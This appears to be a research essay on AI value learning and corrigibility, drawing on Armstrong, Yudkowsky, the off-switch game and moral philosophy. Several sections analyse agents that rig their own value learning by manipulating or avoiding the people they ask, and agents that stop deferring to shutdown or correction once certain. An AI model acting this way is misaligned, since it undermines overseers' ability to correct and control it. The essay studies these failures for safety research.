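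This could happen with the welfare weight. Suppose p is just a number that goes to 1 whenever the programmer says the ideal is 1, no matter how the agent got him to say it. If the agent lets him answer freely, it expects 11.4, as before. If it forces him to say 1, it will take B and score 24. So it forces him, for the same reason the hedonistic agent took the pill.

An agent that really aimed at the ideal would learn nothing from a forced answer, because the answer would be the same whatever the ideal was. Its p would stay at 0.1, and it would score 10 instead of 11.4. But a designer can't build such an agent just by attaching probabilities to goals. Yudkowsky points out that a system whose goals have adjustable probabilities has the same structure as one whose goals have adjustable strengths, and that "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one."

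### Agents that steer their own learning

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could manipulate the answers without force. It could ask people when they were tired, word the questions in a leading way, or pick the people most likely to give a certain answer. In his main example, an agent assigns a 50% probability to cake being the right thing to value and 50% to death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which value is right before it acts.

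If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will bake the cake or cause the deaths depending on the answer. Dewey's approach, correctly applied, gives asking a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent should ask. But if the designer's formula scores the agent's later actions by its present 50–50 split, asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. That is less than 1.5, so the agent causes three deaths without asking. Armstrong says this mistake is easy to make without noticing, and that Dewey's paper partly mixes the two approaches. The agent with p = 0.1 would make the same mistake if it scored its later choices by its average weight of 0.28. It would value finding out at 9.96 and stay as it was.

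Using the right formula isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that it will be told cake is right if it asks, but it won't update its probabilities until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easy option, it would make an extra effort to get the answer.

A learner of ordinary facts doesn't behave like this. If you are certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince you it's going to rain, you should already believe it's going to rain. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values, and calls it *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate utility function and every action, the agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the action:

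average of P(U is correct, after the action) = P(U is correct, now)

The agent can still learn a great deal. It might expect to go from 50% to either 0% or 100%, as long as it thinks the two are equally likely.

This rule can still leave the agent with a reason to avoid learning about its values. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, but expects a reliable source to tell it that the right one to value is the harder one to produce. Hearing this wouldn't favour cake over death on average, so the rule allows the agent to treat it as information. But the agent would want to avoid hearing it, because it could then produce only 1 unit of what it values, whereas it expects 1.5 without hearing it. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it must hold given any fact. He adds that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the stronger rule may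 be too strict to be useful.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops this with the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever career the parent names, and banking brings 10 units of reward to medicine's 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the child discovers what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *uninfluenceable*, because facts about the world determine what the child will learn. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is *riggable*. The child would ask the mother even if this cost 1 unit, for a total of 9, although asking the father would leave it 1 unit better off by the standard of either career.

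In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*, but the choice still affects which answer the child gets. Armstrong and colleagues show that this can matter, using the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to wanting that side to lose. The chance that it will want White to win is one half either way, but losing at chess is easier than winning, so it changes its goal.

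They also trained simulated agents to walk around a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and the parents in two more. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. They took the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with an uninfluenceable one, which pursued whatever goal she would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the uninfluenceable learner |
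|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner avoids asking a question because it already knows the answer will be unfavorable. In the second, it crosses the grid to be told something it already knows, because its goal changes only when it is told. Both are toy environments built to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it would arise elsewhere.

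Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the ideal by something the agent can't affect. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If the agent is told to pursue whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what was written. If it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it is told to pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it again can't set the reward, because it couldn't learn what someone else would have written by writing its own message.

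This remedy makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must work out much of it rigorously in advance. But if they could be sure of getting that right, they would have less need for an agent that accepts correction.

Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes a way to let people change an agent's values that requires no ideal. When the agent receives a signal to change its utility function, its score is adjusted by a fixed amount so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose by the change. If the agent with λ = 0.2 expects 10, and would expect 24 after changing to λ = 1, the adjustment is −14 and it expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to seek or prevent the change. It also has no reason to look after the equipment that receives the signal,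 and it would sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain now. The agent lets others change its weight, but it never concludes that 0.2 was mistaken.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Many people hoped that uncertainty about values would make an agent willing to be switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot has a positive incentive to let a human switch it off if it is uncertain what she wants and she is reasonably rational. In the paper's model, the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she will stop the robot whenever the plan is bad.

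The robot's incentive to wait depends on its uncertainty. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision one time in ten. While the robot is uncertain, waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5, still more than the 2 it expects from going ahead. Once it is sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so it goes ahead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that a robot that knows things the human doesn't will sometimes avoid being switched off even if she is perfectly rational. They also find that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

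An agent that expects to learn might not defer to its programmers even at the start. Let p be 0.1 again, and suppose the programmers know the ideal weight and offer to switch the agent off and choose between A and B themselves. They would carry out either option slightly less well, which would reduce the value of the result by 1 unit. The agent can expect 10 if it acts on its present estimate, 11.4 − 1 = 10.4 if it lets them take over, and 11.4 if it can learn the ideal from them and then act on it. So it prefers to use them as a source of information and stay switched on.

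The problem of *fully updated deference* is that once an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as an objection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, to a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, that relies on the agent being uncertain about what people want. In the paper's example, an AI means to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and can learn that from people, but it has no doubt about making the paperclips.

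The selfish agent could be in the same position. If it considers only weights of 0.2 and 0.25, it will choose A whichever is right, because B scores 8 or 9. If the ideal weight is 1, no evidence will lead the agent to it, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Even if the programmers insist that the ideal is 1, the agent can only treat their statement as evidence about whether 0.2 or 0.25 is more likely.

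Defenders of value uncertainty reply that an agent isn't always wrong to stop deferring. If it started with a reasonable range of candidates and interpreted the evidence correctly, it may come to know the ideal better than its programmers do, and obeying them when they are mistaken would serve the ideal worse. In the defenders' view, the fault lies in leaving out the right candidate or misreading the evidence, and perhaps an agent would still have something to learn for a long time. Critics answer that designers wanted an agent that accepts correction because they expected to make errors of that kind. I think the critics are right, because an agent's doubts about λ can lead it to accept correction only of errors that it already thinks it might have made.

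### What the uncertain agent protects

The agent still defends its rule for what counts as evidence about the ideal, though it no longer defends a weight of 0.2. Suppose that p is 0.1 and the agent treats whatever Alice says as the ideal weight. She is about to tell it, so it expects to score 11.4. Someone offers it a pill that would make it trust Bob in the same way instead. Under its present rule, what Bob says is not evidence about the ideal, and he is equally likely to say 0.2 or 1. After the pill, it would be equally likely to take B or A, so it values the pill at 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.8 and refuses.

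An agent that relied on Bob would refuse to rely on Alice for the same reason. The rule is therefore what Yudkowsky later called a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, as λ was for the agent that was certain of its values. If Bob is the one who knows the ideal, the agent that relies on Alice will learn this from her only if she happens to say so.

A designer could make the agent uncertain about Alice and Bob as well. It might then trust whichever of them had the better record. But while we can check weather forecasts against the weather, the agent can observe the ideal weight only through things it already counts as evidence. To judge Alice's and Bob's records, it needs a further rule about what counts as getting the ideal right, and it will protect that rule instead.

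Yudkowsky noticed a similar circle in his own proposal. The AI believes its programmers' statements about Friendliness because it believes that programmers are reliable, and it believes this because they told it so. He thinks the circle is harmless if the programmers are reliable, but limits how much the AI can trust them. An untrustworthy programmer would also claim to be trustworthy, so the claim can't remove a doubt the AI has on other grounds. If the AI learns enough about human nature to suspect a 0.2% chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything, nothing they say will make it more than 99.8% confident. If they claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, it will probably read their "99%" as 95% from then on.

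A deliberate lie would do more damage than an honest mistake, because the AI would expect liars to have tampered with its methods for detecting lies too, and might come to doubt nearly everything they had given it. Yudkowsky hoped that a further principle, *causal validity semantics*, would help it recover. An AI with this principle regards its code as the result of what its programmers were trying to do, and looks for places where the process went wrong. According to Alex_Altair's summary, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, this could let the AI repair errors in the basic design of its goal system. For instance, it could discover that its programmers never meant it to rely on Alice alone. But it would then be judging the design by its programmers' intentions, and it would have the same reason to protect that standard as it had to protect its rule about Alice.

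Yudkowsky expected the AI to eventually ask how the programmers themselves know about Friendliness. If they learned it from something else, the AI could try to consult that source directly and correct their mistakes. If the ideal weight is 1 only because the programmers say so, they can't be mistaken about it. In that case, the AI has learned what they want it to value, but not that 0.2 was wrong.

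## What would give an ideal authority over the agent that pursues it?

An agent built to pursue an ideal will regard any departure from it as a mistake. But suppose the agent with λ = 0.2 has no such aim and, when told that the ideal weight is 1, replies that it doesn't care. An ideal has *authority* over an agent if the agent has a reason to change its values when they fall short of the ideal. Philosophers disagree about what could give an ideal this authority, and an agent that doesn't yet care about the ideal is a hard test for all of their answers.

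### The agent's own better-informed self

On some views, the ideal is whatever the agent would want under better conditions. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and on Railton's account that makes them good for Lonnie.

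The better self advises the agent rather than serving as a model to copy. Michael Smith explained why with a version of Watson's squash player, who is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of the player would be calm and shake hands, but would advise the angry player to walk away.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis required imagination as well as knowledge. He proposed that something is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Someone about to spend $10,000 on a piano may know that the same money would save several people from malaria. If he vividly imagined those people, he might want to be someone who gave the money away.

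On these views, an agent can be wrong about what to value even if there are no facts about value independent of agents. But suppose full information and vivid imagination would raise our agent's λ from 0.2 to 0.8. If this is only a prediction about how the agent would change, it is no different from the prediction that a pill would raise λ, and the agent had reason to refuse the pill.

The agent does have a reason to care if the information corrects one of its beliefs, such as its belief about how much others would gain from option B. Many of the persuasive examples are of this kind. A man devoted to his puppy would stop caring about its happiness if he learned that it was a mindless robot, because he only ever wanted to make a conscious animal happy. An agent whose utility function is stored in a file can learn everything there is to know while λ remains 0.2. Idealisation then only corrects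 its beliefs and plans. It can do more only for agents whose values are unsettled, such as most people, or the agent that had no exact weight between 0.2 and 0.5.

It isn't clear that anyone could be fully informed. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one person can't know what every possible life is like, because some experiences depend on ignorance. Someone who remembers living in a city can't experience life in a closed religious community as a person who has known nothing else does. An idealized adviser might avoid this problem by forgetting each life before trying the next and then recovering all the memories together. But Sobel doubted that there is a single correct way to react to so many conflicting memories. He also pointed out that a vastly superior adviser might think of our ordinary lives as we think of life with severe brain damage, and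 want them to end.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objected that information affects people differently depending on their temperament and concerns. To appreciate every life from the inside, the adviser would have to change so much that she might no longer be a version of the person she was advising. If so, it's unclear why her reactions should count for more than a stranger's.

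A critic who had been drawn to this kind of view imagined a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he has no concept for. When he asks if this is conscious, it says the closest short answer is no. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but it warns him this would be a terrible mistake. He knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced this version of himself, but he doesn't know whether the process would show him something valuable or just replace his values.

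In his more ordinary example, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If being fully informed includes reading the novel, the altruist's idealised self may be an egoist.

The order of reading could matter too. Suppose an altruistic novel moves an agent's λ halfway to 1, and an egoistic novel cuts λ to a quarter of its value. An agent that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.6 and then 0.15 if it reads the altruistic novel first. If it reads the egoistic one first, it goes to 0.05 and then 0.525. After reading the same two books, the agent would choose option A in the first case and option B in the second.

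### Choosing how to idealise

The critic's charge of *circularity* concerns how to choose the right idealisation procedure. If the agent's present attitudes determine which procedure is right, the agent can't be mistaken about it, and its attitudes may also conflict. If its idealised attitudes determine this, we first need to know how to idealise them. Endorsement by the resulting agent is too weak a test, since anyone who brainwashed you into maximising paperclips could also make you grateful for the brainwashing.

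Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses this problem as it arises in telling a superintelligent machine what to do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. He extends this idea to humanity, whose *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is, roughly, what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He proposes that the machine act where our extrapolated wishes agree.

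The extrapolation can overrule a desire as well as a belief. Suppose Fred says he should kill Steve to protect other people, but he made up this justification because he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by the murder once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would leave the desire to kill out of Fred's volition.

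Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow our wishes about how to extrapolate, but he accepts that programmers have to write the first procedure for working out what people would want. This *initial dynamic* can then search for a better procedure, and he hopes programmers only need to get it roughly right. But an initial dynamic that gave no weight to Fred's wish to be less hateful might detect no flaw in itself.

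He also limits how much authority a distant extrapolation has. If our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, he doesn't think this is a good reason to fill our lives with it now, though it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He is stricter about what one human being may do to another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend shouldn't override him in the name of Fred's own volition.

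Yudkowsky tells people who ask why they should care about their extrapolated volition that whatever they think they should care about instead is also a product of their minds, so the extrapolation already takes it into account. This may reassure someone who worries that CEV ignores justice or God, but it doesn't help an agent that can see that the extrapolation would begin with its concerns and end by abandoning them. Fred, by contrast, accepts the correction about the boxes because he wanted the diamond all along.

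One response to *indeterminacy*, the worry that different procedures give different answers, is to rely on what the answers have in common. Perhaps none of the people you could plausibly become would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Similarly, the agents that ended up at 0.15 and 0.525 disagree about A and B, but both would give up 1 unit of their own welfare for others to gain 10. The agent can treat refusing that trade as a mistake without knowing which of the two is its true ideal.

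The remaining objection, *passivity*, is that an agent that only ever tries to match its idealised self never makes up its own mind. Suppose it believes that it should do whatever it would do with full information, and then it gets full information. Now it should do whatever it would do in its current situation. But that depends on what it decides, so it has nothing to copy. The critic concluded that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the critic thought the friend was free to reject both that self and the procedure that produced it.

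If he's right, the ideal has authority only while the agent chooses to give it authority. An agent that does so must keep some procedure of idealisation fixed, at least until that procedure selects another. The agent with λ = 0.2 could refuse, and the idealised-self account doesn't show that refusing would be a mistake.

### A question the agent already asks

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that what you should do is whatever you would try to do if you were fully informed. He imagines programmers who tell an AI to do what they want. The AI then changes the programmers so that they strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms.

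Yudkowsky compares this AI to a strange calculator. An ordinary calculator is built to find the sum when you enter 2 + 3. The strange one is built to find what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so any number it displays is correct. He thinks a person who wonders what is right is like the ordinary calculator, because "right" names a fixed question. That question includes how to keep one's friends from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and many other things. People can't state all of it, just as the calculator can't print a diagram of its own circuits, but they can get the answer wrong.

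The philosopher Toby Ord asked how an agent could revise its values on this view, using the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and after that no argument would change her mind again. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to arguments that would change it. We might therefore say that she should maximise everyone's pleasure, even before she hears the arguments.

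Mary starts with a welfare weight of λ = 0, but her question already leads to λ = 1. Maximising suffering wouldn't become right if someone drugged her into wanting to do it, however much she approved of it afterwards. Unlike an argument she is disposed to accept, which can correct her values, a drug can only change what she does.

This makes the ideal's authority easier to explain, because Mary has been asking the question all along. She holds the question fixed, including her standards for what counts as an argument. A paperclip maximiser asks a different question. It might fully understand what humans mean by "right" and have no reason to care. Several readers, including Ord, thought this made Yudkowsky a moral relativist or anti-realist. He replied by contrasting the paperclip maximiser with the ancient Greeks, who shared enough of our moral starting point for us to say that we have made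 progress since.

The account still has to specify which of an agent's responses belong to its question. Yudkowsky said that the extrapolation can't be defined as whatever the extrapolation recommends, because a program with that definition would either run forever or accept any answer. Someone has to choose a definition, and he regards this choice as a moral judgement that others could challenge. He also accepts that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. He suggested that an AI consider all the orders and see where the conclusions agree.

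Ord raised another difficulty with chains of approval. Suppose an agent approves of any argument that moves its λ by no more than 0.3. At 0.2, it would approve of changing to 0.5, and at 0.5 it would approve of changing to 0.8. But at 0.2 it wouldn't approve of changing to 0.8. Whether 0.8 is a correction or a corruption depends on whether the agent asks if it would have approved of 0.8 at the start, or only if it would approve of each step.

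If the agent with λ = 0.2 is open to arguments as Mary is, it may be wrong about its weight by its own standards. But if it is only asking which option is best at a weight of 0.2, then option A is the right answer, and nobody has shown that it should ask a different question.

### A truth that doesn't depend on the agent

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If it's true that everyone's welfare matters equally, an agent that acts on a weight of 0.2 has the wrong weight, even if no amount of reflection would change its mind. But it's hard to explain how the truth of that claim could be a reason for an agent that isn't moved by it.

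In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if they could become motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from motives they already have. His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. The man has no reason to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew the facts. Williams also allowed that reasoning could be imaginative and create new desires, so his view doesn't restrict people to working out how to get what they want now.

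Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. Williams would agree that Owen has a reason if he could come to want to join by reasoning from his present motives. Otherwise, Williams thinks the family's claim can only mean that they would like him to join, or that it would be better if he did.

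Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to stop. We can call the man cruel or selfish, but Williams thought it was a mistake to insist that he also has a reason to be kinder. The agent with λ = 0.2 is a less extreme case because it already cares somewhat about others, so sound reasoning might lead it to care more. A maximiser with λ = 0 and no other motive would have no concern for others on which such reasoning could build.

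John McDowell replied in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) that people can come to see a reason without reasoning their way to it, through their upbringing or occasionally through something like a religious conversion. Once Owen appreciated a reason to join, it could explain what he did, even if no argument from his old motives would have led him to appreciate it. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagined someone who has thought carefully and knows all the facts, but still has no desire to avoid agony tomorrow. Parfit held that this person has a reason to avoid it anyway. Anyone who agrees should reject Williams's condition, although Williams's defenders can say that Parfit has only restated the disagreement.

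Realism at least clearly distinguishes conversion from brainwashing, because only conversion leads to the truth. But the convert can't use this difference to tell which has happened, since both could leave him equally sure. To learn about moral truth, a realist agent has to hold fixed some view about which experiences and arguments are evidence of it. If the agent with λ = 0.2 doesn't regard anything as evidence about its weight, then under realism it could be wrong about that weight forever without finding out.

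### Would every agent reach the same values?

Authority would be less of a problem if every agent that reflected well enough came to care about the same things. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that all fully rational agents would agree on what to want in any given circumstances.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how an artificial agent might reason its way to ethics. He begins with the collapse argument, that any standard an agent uses to judge its final goal is its real final goal. He adds that changing the goal without such a standard would be arbitrary. He calls this *Hume's dilemma*.

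Petersen answers that complex goals are unfinished. An agent that wants to maximise paperclips still has to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because everyone who might have used them is dead. It can settle these questions by looking for the most coherent combination of its beliefs and desires. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the agent but too formal to be another goal. If the agent decides that only clips someone might use count, it has a reason to keep people alive.

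Petersen then argues that a coherent agent's goals must agree over time. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like the man Parfit described, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her there. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that being a single agent involves cooperating with one's future selves. He adds that there is no sharp line between an agent's future selves and other agents, so a superintelligence that understood this might extend the same cooperation to everyone.

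This last step is the weak one, because an agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 already agrees with its future selves, which have the same λ. It can accept that the line between itself and others is blurred and still give others less weight. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he described his earlier argument as "pretty cold" comfort.

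That paper also identifies a danger in letting beliefs influence goals. In wishful thinking, people believe the world is as they want it to be. Petersen calls the reverse "thinkful wishing", in which people change their desires to fit the world, like someone who can't reach the grapes and decides they never wanted them. This makes beliefs and desires more coherent, so an agent that found generosity difficult could become more coherent by ceasing to value it.

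Some writers on self-improving AI have proposed more general *convergence theories*. These usually claim that an agent's revisions will get smaller over time, and that agents will reach much the same values wherever they start. Only the second claim would help here, because an agent could also settle on terrible values. An agent could accept new values after checking that, by its old values, they are no worse in any situation it might still face. For example, a code might permit private revenge on muggers only if the courts fail to punish them. Once the courts never fail, the agent can adopt a simpler code that forbids revenge. Agents might also converge by bargaining. But in both cases they judge the change by their old values, and some of these theories predict that agents will converge on pursuing power rather than on concern for others.

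Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that intelligence places very little constraint on final goals. If no intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then a society that badly wanted to build one would have to fail even with huge resources and a million years, which he finds very hard to believe. His argument concerns which agents could exist, so it leaves open whether most agents that we actually build would converge on similar goals.

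Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue, as Dung reports in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, that even humans can reconsider their goals and ask whether those goals are morally defensible. We might expect a superintelligence to do the same. But an agent that can answer this question needn't change its goals in response. It could write excellent papers on ethics and still make paperclips. Convergence would give an ideal authority over agents that already revise their values in the right way, and the agent with λ = 0.2 might not be one of them.

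### Values the agent only partly understands

Most people who come to care about something new already care about it a little but don't yet fully see its value. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) presents this as a problem for decision theory. People can't know what durian, a strong-smelling fruit, tastes like until they try it. Becoming a parent is a greater change because it can also alter what a person cares about. Paul compares it to a chance to become a vampire when all the vampires you know are delighted with their new lives but are judging them by a vampire's preferences.

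Psychologists who model such choices reply that past experience is often a good guide to unfamiliar things. Someone who likes red and green grapes can reasonably expect to like yellow ones. Past experience is less helpful if the new experience will change the preferences on which the prediction is based. Paul suggests that people could choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, which makes an interest in discovery the fixed standard. An agent that was curious about having a λ of 1 could satisfy its curiosity by changing, but it wouldn't learn from this that 0.2 was too low.

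Agnes Callard thinks people usually change more gradually and with more insight. Thomason, in a review of Callard's *Aspiration*, uses the example of becoming a parent. People read about parenthood, imagine it and spend time with children, and the decision is one part of this longer process.

Callard's best-known example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to value music for its own sake, though she doesn't yet know what she would be valuing. A classmate who only wants a good grade would be content to get it without learning to appreciate music. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard says that the student acts on a *proleptic reason*. She knows that her appreciation of music is defective and feels a need to improve it. For now, she may rely on more familiar motives, such as admiration for her teacher or the promise of a treat after an hour of listening, while recognising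 that they aren't the real point.

Callard contrasts this with making better use of values one already has. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she agrees that people make progress when they overcome weakness of will, or when they acquire or drop a desire on the basis of their present values. The music student's progress is different because the value that will fully explain her efforts is the one she is trying to acquire. This challenges Williams's view. If she can't reason her way from her present motives to a full appreciation of music, his view seems to imply that she doesn't yet have the reason she is trying to act on.

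Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that a proleptic reason is really two reasons, an ordinary one that the student has and an aspirational one that she doesn't have yet. He also finds it strange that Callard's students respect music but have no desire to listen to it. A more natural example is a student who has enjoyed a few pieces and wants to find out what else there is. She already cares about music a little, so Williams could easily explain her reason.

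On either description, the student's partial grasp gives her a standard she can use. She can notice that she is only following the melody, or that the class teaches exam technique rather than listening. She holds fixed the aim of understanding music better, and some trust in people who seem to understand it already, rather than a finished set of values. But a partial grasp doesn't guarantee that she is learning about something valuable. A recruit to a cult may also begin with a vague sense that he is missing something, defer to those who claim to have found it, and later feel that everything has become clear.

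A partial grasp of a value also gives no reason to someone who lacks that grasp. The classmate who only wants a good grade isn't aspiring to anything, however valuable music may be. Similarly, of two agents with λ = 0.2, one might think it has only begun to appreciate other people's welfare, while the other thinks 0.2 is exactly right. They could make the same choices as long as neither reconsiders its weight, but Callard's account gives only the first a reason to try to change.

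## Can a selfish agent find its own selfishness flawed?

The agent with λ = 0.2 gives its own welfare five times the weight of anyone else's, so whoever programs it has to specify which individual "its own" refers to. Some ways of doing this give the agent a reason to object to its own selfishness, even if it has no ideal to compare itself with.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes three possible designs. In one, the agent's utility depends on what it perceives, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward arriving through its input channel. If the reward comes from sensors in the agent's own body, the agent will look after that body and care about other people's pain only where it affects its own.

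A designer could instead give the agent a fixed utility function about the world that includes a description of the agent detailed enough to identify it. Dai thinks people can't start out this way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves.

In the remaining design, the agent's utility function narrows with each observation. The agent starts out caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed what it has. Suppose eight identical agents wake up in numbered rooms, four with red floors and four with blue. At first, each cares equally about all eight. An agent that sees a red floor stops caring about the four on blue floors, and when it then reads the number 3 on its door, it cares only about itself.

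Dai assumes that evolution made people selfish and asks how their selfishness works as a way of making decisions. One reader suggested that infants learn concern for themselves and for others in much the same way, but learn less concern for others because they feel others' emotions only faintly. That might explain why someone's λ is between 0 and 1, but it would not show whether λ is too low.

### The coin that landed tails

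Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) causes trouble for two of these designs. Omega, who is completely honest and can predict anyone's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

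and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But suppose you first hear about the game when Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails. Paying will now cost you $100 and bring you nothing.

The discussion under Dai's post works through a simplified AIXI that starts by giving equal probability to a world where the coin lands heads and a world where it lands tails. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails world a probability of 1. Paying then scores −100, so it refuses. (Some readers doubted that the real AIXI has a definite answer. It can only model worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so it can't find itself in any world it considers.)

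The narrowing agent also refuses, but it does so because its values have changed. It can still think about the heads world, but it stopped caring about anyone there when it saw tails. Before the toss, both agents would have preferred to be agents that pay. Neither is reflectively consistent, because each would want to replace its own design if it knew the game was coming.

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky gives a version of the problem with $1,000 and $1 million, and says paying is the only reflectively consistent answer. An agent that expected many such problems would modify itself to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a theory meant for agents whose desires conflict over time. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so it pays. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents using several versions of this theory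 would keep their properties over time.

Nesov left open whether paying counts as winning, and an agent might not care what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. That indifference is harder to defend in a symmetrical version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while an agent that cares only about the result it has seen refuses and gains nothing.

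The best policy also depends on whom the agent expects to meet. One reader imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third.

### Two copies and one choice

The same discussion includes a case without a predictor. An egoist is about to step into a copying machine. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

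Suppose the egoist thinks it is equally likely to end up as either copy. The egoist's expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the chooser takes the 1 unit, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives the other copy 2 units, so the egoist wants the chooser to give. But once the chooser knows which copy it is, it gets 1 by taking and 0 by giving, so it takes. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before it enters the machine.

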